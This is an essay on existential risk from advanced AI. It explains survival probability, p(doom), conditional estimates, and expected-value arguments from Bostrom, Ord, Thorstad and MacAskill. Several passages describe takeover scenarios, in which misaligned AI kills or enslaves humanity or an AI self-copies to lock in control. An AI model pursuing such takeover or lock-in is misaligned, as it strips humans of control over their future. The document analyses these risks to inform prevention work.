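# The Chance of Surviving Advanced AI and the Expected Value of the Future

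## What a survival probability says and what it leaves out

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the survival probability is the chance that no existential catastrophe happens within some period. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. People who work on AI more often state the chance that a catastrophe does happen, which they call p(doom). A survival probability of 90% is equivalent to a p(doom) of 10% if "doom" means existential catastrophe and both figures cover the same years. People often don't specify the definition, the period, or both.

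The worry concerns systems more capable than people. The leading AI companies aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that goes further and substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects the technology to be fatal, and its argument has four steps. First, AI progress has no ceiling at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, programs went in about a year from never winning a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. Second, a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals. Third, with anything like present methods, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. Fourth, a system that much more capable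 than people, with the wrong goals, would kill them.

Some people doubt each step of the argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, accepts that a brilliant mind could care only about making paperclips, but thinks that intelligence and decent goals are harder to separate than the argument requires. AI could also cause a catastrophe while doing what its users want. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, says experts describe two broad dangers: loss of control, and people turning very powerful AI into a weapon.

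### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the three terms. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses it to cover extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

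How much must the world lose before a misfortune counts? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works towards a test that uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In a simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but finds 50% reasonable too. Take a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, and suppose that the future is now worth 0.4 in expectation. A dictatorship then seizes the whole world. People have a 5% chance of overthrowing it and regaining their old prospects, and otherwise the future is worth next to nothing. Expected value drops from 0.4 to 0.02,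 a loss of 95%, so the seizure of power is an existential catastrophe even though recovery remains possible. If the definition required that the value actually be lost, nobody living under the dictatorship could be certain that a catastrophe had happened.

One person can hold a different probability for each of the three events. Imagine a researcher, Nadia, who puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 20%. She thinks a takeover would have a 40% chance of killing everyone, which gives an 8% chance of extinction by takeover. She adds 2% for extinction by some other route, such as an engineered plague, for a total of 10%. She also sees an 8% chance that a human dictator uses obedient AI to make his rule permanent, with no takeover by AI and no extinction. If she counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe, her probability of existential catastrophe is 20 + 2 + 8, or 30%. Nadia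 could therefore give her p(doom) as 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on which event she takes the term to mean.

People's actual views differ in the same way. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that large fractions of humanity would die in a takeover but that extinction seems unlikely. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, defines takeover by who is in charge. In lectures that Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*, Christiano described AI systems that "call the shots" and that no president could stop. He thought many people would probably die, but he called the outcome terrible even if they did not.

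A forecast also needs a date. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) uses the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's rule that a prediction should have a definition and a deadline, and few p(doom) figures have both. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave both in September 2026, when he put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as calling 10% a reasonable number for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but also as putting "the existential threat" above 50%, with no date. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering a different question.

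### Probabilities with a condition attached

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the condition. Nadia assigns 8% to a takeover in which everyone dies and 20% to a takeover of any kind, so her probability of extinction given takeover is 8/20, or 40%.

Many alarming statements about AI are conditional, and listeners drop the condition. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction *if* someone builds superintelligence with roughly today's understanding. A reader could agree, putting the chance of extinction under that condition at 95%, and still put the overall risk from this source under 10% if they think there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build it that way (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095).

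A careful speaker may need several figures to describe the risk from AI, as Christiano did in November 2026. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. Wells reports that in the lectures he called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. These estimates are compatible because the 20% covers more kinds of harm than takeover, while the coin flip covers a longer period and assumes that development continues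 as fast as possible.

These probabilities can't be combined freely, though. Christiano also told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. His 10% can't be divided by a third to get a 30% chance of takeover given superintelligence, because the one-in-three figure applies only if there is no slowdown, while the 10% also covers cases where there is one.

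An overall risk estimate averages over what people might do. Suppose someone thinks an AI race would carry a 50% risk and a cautious path a 20% risk, and she expects a race with 60% probability. Her overall risk estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%. This estimate depends on her guesses about how governments and companies will act as well as her guesses about the machines.

### Putting a value on each outcome

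Expected value brings the chance of survival together with the worth of what survives:

EV = P(survival) × E(value given survival) + P(no survival) × E(value given no survival)

"Survival" here means that no existential catastrophe happens, so people living under a permanent dictatorship have not survived. On the scale from 0 to 1, many writers set the value of not surviving at zero, which reduces the formula to the probability of survival multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with a survival probability of 80% and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, giving an expected value of 0.08. Zero is a simplification, because a future in which AI systems took control and left people comfortable might be worth something, and one full of suffering could be worth less than nothing.

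Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree that building superintelligence soon carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Ruth values survival at 0.5 and catastrophe at 0, so building has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. She values holding back at 0.30 because she believes the world would then stagnate, so she would build. The table shows her calculation and three ways Daniel could accept the same 10% and still want to wait.

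| Person | Value given survival | Value given catastrophe | EV of building | EV of the alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Build |
| Daniel, hopeful about waiting | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.485 | Wait |
| Daniel, gloomy about survival | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.30 | Wait |
| Daniel, afraid of worse than extinction | 0.5 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Wait |

The hopeful Daniel expects delay to lead to the same technology later, with a 3% risk instead of 10% (0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485). The gloomy Daniel thinks a rushed success would leave a few companies or governments permanently in charge. The Daniel in the last row shares Ruth's hopes but thinks a catastrophe could cause suffering on a vast scale. Further research into the 10% could settle some of these disagreements more easily than others.

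If catastrophe is valued at zero, building is better than the alternative as long as the risk is below 1 minus the alternative's value divided by the value of survival. That limit is 40% for Ruth and 3% for the hopeful Daniel. For the gloomy Daniel it is zero, so no estimate of the risk, however low, would give him a reason to build. The Daniel who fears something worse than extinction breaks even at a risk of 8% (0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 2 = 0.30), so he would build if the estimate fell by slightly more than two points. The risk a person would accept is different from the risk that person expects, but readers confuse the two. Aaronson wrote that his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger from AI.

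### The level of a risk and the change an action makes

Daniel's 3% also shows why the level of a risk cannot settle a choice by itself. The choice depends on how much acting would change the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, observes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He multiplies the world's population, a little over eight billion, by 0.001. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 2% to 1.9%, so someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can have as much reason to work against it as someone who expects it. If the 0.1% were instead a proportion of the existing risk, the level would matter. A 10% risk would then fall by only 0.01 percentage points, saving about 800,000 lives in expectation.

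A person may also put the risk at 50% and be able to do little or nothing to change it.

The comparison should include the dangers of a world without advanced AI. When Aaronson did state a probability, he gave about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century, such as nuclear war or runaway climate change, much higher than 2%. If the total risk were 10% with AI and 6% without it, forgoing AI would reduce the risk by four percentage points.

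Conditional probabilities can mislead here, because a condition may be evidence of danger without causing it. In Greaves's example, AI has secretly made a dictatorship permanent. When the public discovers this, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the harm was done when power was seized. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what one would infer from it. The same problem arises with a pause in AI development. Governments might pause only after frightening accidents, so catastrophe could be more likely in the worlds where a pause happens, even if the pause makes every one of those worlds safer.

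### Whose interests count, and how to treat a gamble

The value terms in the formula depend on whose interests count. A person-affecting view, in the strict form relevant here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts those of people who might come to exist. On the person-affecting view, a drug that gave everyone alive two hundred healthy years but left them all sterile might be wonderful, if people did not much mind having no children. On most impersonal views, giving it to everyone would be among the worst things anyone had ever done, because it would prevent all later generations from existing.

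The impersonal view most common in this debate adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and Greaves notes that it quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad. What a person-affecting view implies about extinction is less clear, she writes, and some people who give strong priority to reducing suffering doubt that extinction would be bad at all. Gowers's eight million are all people now alive, and counting future generations too would give a far larger number. The choice of view also changes which facts matter. The Redwood Research notes suggest that, on typical worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25% of people in expectation or 90% should make little difference to anyone's actions. On a person-affecting view, hardly anything could matter more than that gap, which is more than five billion deaths.

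Expected value also treats a gamble as being as good as its average. A person who follows the formula would choose an even chance of a future worth 0.90 or one worth nothing over a future worth 0.40 for certain, because the gamble averages 0.45. A risk-averse person may take the 0.40. Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average, and people can differ in it while agreeing on how bad the worst outcome is. It doesn't always favour caution about AI, because a person who thinks the world is precarious without the technology may see holding back as the gamble.

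People who accept all of these tools still disagree about how to use them, and they fall into five groups. The first would maximise the chance of survival and leave the quality of the future to those who live in it. The second would maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. The third would maximise the prospects of people now living. The fourth would cap the risk at some level, whatever the benefit. The fifth would refuse to multiply probability by value, because they think nobody knows the probabilities well enough for the result to mean anything.

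## The view that the chance of survival is what to maximise

Some people accept the whole expected-value formula and still think that, in practice, only the chance of survival is worth working on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached this view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starting from a calculation that at first seems to give utilitarians a reason to advance technology as fast as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than ten trillion worthwhile lives. If minds can run on computers, the figure is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

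Bostrom concluded that technology should advance as safely as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. To see roughly why, suppose the stars stay usable for a billion years and yield value at an even rate. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1% of the total, which equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything.

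The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. A person could value friendship, beauty or noble character and reach the same conclusion, as long as enough of what she values keeps adding up as more people enjoy it and she doesn't heavily discount the future. She does have to give moral weight to people who may never exist. Bostrom accepted that someone concerned only with existing people must weigh safety against speed, and he returned to this trade-off in 2026.

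In *The Precipice*, Ord adds a historical argument. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, a typical mammal species lasts about a million, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion. He argues that the first atomic bomb made human action a greater danger than nature. He puts the existential risk at about one in a hundred in the twentieth century and about one in six in this century. If every century carried a one-in-six risk, humanity would have a 48% chance of lasting four centuries and 16% of lasting ten. Ord infers that the period of high risk will be short, because people will either bring the risk down or destroy themselves.

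He also argues that improving the quality of the future can wait. *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of his book, sets out his three phases for humanity: reach a state where existential risk is low and stays low, reflect at length on what to aim for, and then pursue it. People who survive with their options open can still improve a mediocre society, but extinction can't be reversed, so humanity can't learn to prevent it by trial and error.

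### Maxipok and the conditions under which it works

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

Write S for the survival probability and F for the expected value of the future given survival, and set the value of catastrophe at zero, so that expected value is S × F. If b is doing nothing useful and x is some action, then the gain from x is

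(S_x − S_b) × F_b + S_x × (F_x − F_b)

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making survival better. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call them existential impact and trajectory impact. When the available actions barely change F, the second term is close to zero, and the action that raises S most also raises expected value most.

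Suppose S is 80% and F is 0.5, and a safety programme would raise S to 82%. The first term is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.010. If the programme leaves F unchanged, that is the whole gain. If it concentrates power a little and lowers F by 1%, to 0.495, the second term is about −0.004 and the programme is still worth having. If it lowers F by 5%, to 0.475, the second term is about −0.021 and the programme does more harm than good. The programme breaks even if F falls by about 2.4%. Someone following Maxipok would choose the programme in all three cases. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of a world government that ends a 1% extinction risk but makes every later future 5% worse.

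The rule therefore works only if the available actions differ proportionally much more in their effect on S than on F. F must also be positive, because making survival more likely does harm if the future is worse than nothing. The rule also ignores differences among catastrophes. Replacing a risk of permanent torment with an equal risk of painless extinction would leave S unchanged, so it would not count as an improvement under Maxipok.

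### Dichotomy

Maxipok would be a much safer rule if all surviving futures were worth about the same. MacAskill and Assadi discuss a similar claim, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that likely futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and that nothing people do can make the future's value fall in between. Bostrom thought the idea of existential risk was more useful the more sharply likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones.

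There are three arguments that futures of middling value are less likely than they seem. They seem likely because a permanent world dictator, for example, could be a sadist, a saint or anyone in between, and the society he ruled could vary accordingly.

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would converge on a near-best society. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%.

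One reason to expect this is that people might spend a larger share of their wealth on doing good as they grow richer. Suppose a woman's satisfaction equals 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. An extra unit spent on herself adds about 100/x to her satisfaction, while an extra unit spent on doing good adds 1, so she spends 100 units on herself and gives away the rest. With 1,000 units she gives away 90% of her wealth, and with a million she gives away 99.99%. If people in the future are extremely rich, even those with only a weak wish to do good could spend almost all of their resources on it.

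MacAskill and Assadi answer that the desire that comes to dominate when people are very rich may not be for what is actually good. Rich people might build endless temples to a favoured god, collect star systems as a hobby, or compete to be the richest. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they persuaded him. One reader of the paper replied that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should come to agree as they share evidence, but admitted that this won't reconcile someone whose aim is to help chickens with someone whose aim is to help cows. The reply also works only if such open-minded people hold power, and people today can influence who does.

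**An upper limit on value.** Hardly anyone would trade a future of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace on a restored Earth for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of human extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that value levels off as wellbeing increases. Suppose the value of a future were tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing in suitable units and tanh is a curve that flattens as it approaches 1. A future with W = 3 would already be worth 0.995, and doubling its wellbeing would add less than 0.005. Most futures without a catastrophe might then be nearly as good as possible.

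But the limit would have to lie in a narrow range. If it is too high, most futures fall far short of it, and if it is too low, the world is already close to it and has little to gain by surviving. The value of what people do now would also depend on how much wellbeing there had been in ancient societies or among aliens. If there had been a great deal, anything humanity could add would cover so little of the curve that this part would be almost straight, and the flattening would make little practical difference.

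MacAskill and Assadi's most damaging objection is that badness doesn't seem to level off. Ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. Some futures could then be far worse than extinction, by widely varying amounts, so futures would no longer fall into two clusters. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one solar system of happy people is close to the upper limit of value, while suffering keeps adding up across all 10²² systems, then even a one-in-10²² chance of the worst future would make human survival worse in expectation than extinction, a conclusion no supporter of Maxipok wants.

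The reader who gave the example of chickens and cows also doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who preferred death could choose it. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone created deliberately as a threat. But this argument holds only if the victims can end their lives, and animals on factory farms have no such choice.

If some arrangement of matter produces thousands of times more value than anything else, then a future that doesn't make it is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical substance "valorium". Some evidence suggests that the best experiences are far better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience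 at least twice as intense as the next. But the sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so huge increases in the stimulus produce modest increases in feeling, and there is some sign that pleasure works the same way.

MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this third argument. They warn against believing it just because almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost no possible arrangements of matter are cars, but General Motors still makes cars. Future people will likewise choose how to use resources, so the best use should be compared with the uses they are likely to choose. One commenter thought the best use would very likely still be far more valuable than those.

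Even so, different groups might control different parts of space. If people devoted to the best use of resources held 30% of the star systems and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum, which is in the middle range that was supposed to be empty. A reader replied that with enormous numbers of independent groups, the good and bad ones would average out, and every surviving future would be worth about the same. If each group has an even chance of using its share well, the proportion used well typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points with ten equal groups, but by only half a point with ten thousand. Groups are unlikely to be independent, though. A religion, a constitution or a popular AI system could spread to most of them, and they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

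MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of outcomes should expect a mixture of the two, with plenty of probability on intermediate outcomes. They concede that this conclusion is premature if the best futures would be vastly better where Dichotomy is true, since that case could then dominate the average.

### Whether a bad lock-in is itself a catastrophe

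A supporter of Maxipok can give up strict Dichotomy and keep most of the rule. Lock-in means that values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. One critic of the paper suggested that most lock-ins that predictably take the world away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of following Maxipok.

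This reply covers many of the cases that worry MacAskill and Assadi, including a permanent tyranny, though how many depends on the threshold. Under Greaves's test, a lock-in that destroyed 60% of the future's expected value would count as a catastrophe with a threshold of 50% but not with one of 90%. A lock-in that made everything 5% worse for ever would fall below any reasonable threshold. If supporters of Maxipok lowered the threshold enough to include it, they would no longer be maximising survival in any ordinary sense. The disagreement is therefore about how common large but undramatic losses are, and whether anyone can do much about them.

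We may be unable to influence F, whatever its possible values, if only catastrophes have permanent effects and the effects of wars, dictatorships and cultural changes all fade in time. MacAskill and Assadi, however, think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals had not drifted. Star systems may also be easy to defend because they are so far apart, so the first division of space could last. A commenter doubted that even such an AI would stay the same, because new evidence could change how it understood its own concepts.

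Maxipok also has a practical defence. The same critic pointed out that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, so it should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. Maxipok is also easier to agree on, since the governments of the United States, China and Russia could all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape what comes after. That is a good reason to make survival a shared aim in negotiations. It's a weaker reason for an individual to prioritise survival when choosing a career or where to donate, because individuals don't need a rival government's consent.

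### Survival when the odds look hopeless

Some people think survival is so unlikely that maximising its probability seems pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered them a different measure in "Death with Dignity". He published it on April Fools' Day in 2022, and the title was partly a joke, but the argument was serious. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* restates his argument as saying that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a workable plan for aligning AI, and that people should maximise the log odds of survival by aiming for a more dignified death.

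If p is the chance of survival, the odds of survival are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base 2 logarithms, log odds are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

| Change in survival probability | Gain in probability | Odds before and after | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1 percentage point | 1:99 to 2:98 | 1.01 bits |
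| From 50% to 51% | 1 percentage point | 50:50 to 51:49 | 0.06 bits |

In log odds, the first improvement is about 18 times as large as the second and equal to a rise from 50% to 67%. In expected value, the two improvements are equal, because each adds one percentage point to the chance of the same future.

Yudkowsky uses log odds because he thinks success probably follows an S-shaped curve. When a problem is far from solved, a good piece of work hardly changes the probability of success, but it can still make as much progress towards a solution as it would in a more hopeful situation. That progress is fully counted when success is measured in log odds. He also wanted to guard against wishful thinking. People who believe that everyone will die unless a particular miracle occurs tend to plan as if it will, which leaves them unprepared for any other piece of luck.

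For one person with a single settled estimate, the probability of survival and its log odds always favour the same option, because log odds rise whenever probability rises. They can favour different options when she is unsure how bad things are. Suppose she gives equal credence to a hopeful picture, in which survival has a 50% chance, and a grim one, in which it has a 1% chance. One project would raise 50% to 60% and do nothing in the grim picture. Another would raise 1% to 3% and do nothing in the hopeful one. The first adds 5 percentage points on average and the second adds 1, but the second raises average log odds more, by 0.81 bits compared with 0.29. Log odds are a fair way to measure progress on a hard problem but a poor guide to which project to choose. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the first project, since it adds five times as much to the chance of survival.

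*Don't die with dignity* accepts the goal of maximising log odds for the sake of argument but rejects the "dignity" framing as demotivating and depressing. The "outs" in its title are the cards that could still win a losing hand. Playing to outs may keep some people working, but it also comes close to the habit Yudkowsky warned about, of staking everything on one hoped-for development.

### How much survival is worth if the danger keeps returning

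Bostrom and Ord rely on the enormous size of the future that survival would make possible. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about risk undermines their argument. If every century is dangerous, humanity probably won't last long, so saving it from this century's danger gains little.

He starts from a model that Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, had used to show that reducing the risk could be of "large, but not overwhelming" value. Every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

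v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. With r at 1% it is worth 99.

Suppose people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, a total of v/r. The expected gain is therefore f × v, whatever the value of r, so even eliminating this century's risk gains only v. For example, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 100v, which is also a gain of 0.1v.

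If later centuries count and each is equally dangerous, a fixed reduction in risk is worth less to someone who thinks the risk is high. Removing one percentage point gains 0.05v when the risk is 20% and v when it is 1%. Gowers's figure of eight million lives was the same at any level of risk because he counted only people now alive.

A gain of 0.1v is still substantial, since it equals the value of ten years of everything humanity does. But on this model, work on existential risk has to be weighed against other good causes. Thorstad notes that cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more. The model poses another problem for Maxipok. If the risk stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ever is zero whatever anyone does.

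A second paper, Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), applies the same reasoning to a famous calculation from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives. The calculation is correct if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years. But for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be no more than about two in a million. A reduction that sounds tiny may therefore require the risk in every century to be roughly a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this one.

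Thorstad adds growth to the simple model by letting the value of a century rise, first in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed and then in proportion to the square of that number. He also considers a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for a dangerous period that a civilisation may not survive. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, using his formulas.

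| Assumption about the future | Risk now 20% | Risk now 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value, constant risk | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 10v |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 1,990v |
| Constant value, risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 16v | 1v |

With growth alone, pessimism still weakens the case for work to reduce the risk. In the last row it strengthens the case, because a long and safe future comes right after the danger, and cutting a large risk by a tenth removes more risk than cutting a small one by a tenth.

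Much larger growth could change the conclusion even if risk did not fall. In a forum discussion of Thorstad's argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader objected that later centuries could be worth more than a billion times as much as this one, since humanity uses so little even of the sun's energy. If that jump came next century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth about 80 million v. If it came only after 100 centuries at 20% risk, it would add 0.02v to the value of the same reduction, because humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

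The time-of-perils reply depends just as much on timing. If the danger lasts ten centuries instead of two, 16v falls to 2.8v, and if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the value falls to 0.1v. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does and might do better to enjoy the time he has.

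Later risk also has to be very low. In Ord's example, quoted in *What is existential security*, a constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, much less than it has lasted so far. If the risk instead began at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because good institutions can protect humanity for many centuries and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent.

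Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting risk to fall inadequate. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but says little about how wisdom would reduce risk so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 this century. A colony on Mars would probably not stop an AI system that could take over the Earth.

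These objections make a fall in risk uncertain, but a person who gave only a 10% chance to the scenario in the table's last row, and otherwise expected constant risk, would still value the cut at about 1.7v rather than 0.1v. Suppose instead that the risk is constant but unknown, with every level from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of extinction is then one half in the first century, one third in the second if humanity survives the first, and one quarter in the third if it survives the second. The chance falls because survival is evidence that the risk was low all along. The expected number of future centuries is infinite, but only because of the small credence given to extremely low risks, so anyone who distrusts arguments from small chances of enormous value should distrust this one too.

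Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI itself could make us safe. Bostrom has suggested that a single superintelligent authority could manage every later existential risk. For someone who thinks AI is the main danger, this is the most natural way for the period of danger to be short, since AI could end the risk within decades of creating it. But an authority strong enough to prevent every future catastrophe could also decide how everyone lives from then on, in which case the value of survival would depend heavily on who had built it and what they wanted.

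## The view that the quality of survival matters as much

Humanity could survive this century and still waste most of the value its future could have had. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks more value depends on how good the future will be if people survive than on whether they survive. He and Philip Trammell compare the two in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the last part of an essay series, and conclude that improving the future deserves at least comparable priority to ensuring survival.

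### The model and its assumptions

MacAskill and Trammell measure value by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Their scale runs from 0, the extinction of all such life, to 1, a best feasible future, which is so good that a person thinks there is only a one-in-10,000 chance of a better one.

They ignore everything before the year 2100, on the grounds that nearly all the value at stake lies in the very long run. Let S be the chance of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe, q the chance of then lasting for something like a billion years, and F the expected value of the future if humanity does both. Then

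EV = S × q × F + S × (1 − q) × (value of failing later) + (1 − S) × (value of failing this century)

MacAskill and Trammell set the value of both kinds of failure at about zero, which removes the last two terms. They also assume that nobody alive today can change q. It then multiplies every option by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, so they drop it:

EV ≈ S × F

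They assume as well that F is positive.

We can drop q even if later survival is unlikely, because a q of one half would halve the gains from both raising S and raising F. Thorstad's doubts about whether the danger will ever pass therefore weaken the case for both kinds of work compared with, say, reducing poverty, but don't favour one over the other. MacAskill and Trammell admit that q isn't really fixed, but they think work to raise it would look more like work on F than work on S, because it would also involve making society wiser and better at cooperating.

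### Why F has more room to rise

Forethought's illustrative figures, which are close to MacAskill's own views, are 80% for S and 10% for F, giving an expected value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point would increase the expected value to 0.081, and raising F by one point would increase it to 0.088. The second gain is eight times as large because the ratio of the gains is S/F.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in how far S and F fall short of 100%. S falls short by 20 points and F by 90, so a 1% cut in each shortfall adds 0.2 points to S and 0.9 points to F. The first change adds 0.0002 to expected value and the second adds 0.0072, 36 times as much. In general, this ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S).

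The ratio is the same if people solve each problem completely. MacAskill (2025) calculates in *Better Futures* that making survival certain would add 2% of the value of a best feasible future, while raising F to 100% would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the starting figures. MacAskill and Trammell regard the first, third and fourth rows as a reasonable range and lean towards the higher ratios. The last two rows apply their formulas to people who expect a catastrophe.

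| S | F | Gain from one point of F, relative to one point of S | Gain from cutting F's shortfall by 1%, relative to the same cut for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Raising F brings the larger gain whenever S is greater than F. If F is 10%, this holds for any risk of catastrophe below 90%. MacAskill acknowledges in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that the argument fails for people with a very high p(doom).

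An F of 10% doesn't have to mean a miserable future. MacAskill compares utopia to Cockaigne, the land of plenty that medieval peasants imagined. Those peasants might have thought today's rich countries had achieved it, yet these countries are far from perfect. What people now imagine as utopia might fall short in the same way. The value of the future may also be the product of many separate factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they use the resources of space. If there were six such factors and people achieved 70% of what was possible on each, the future would have only about 12% of its possible value.

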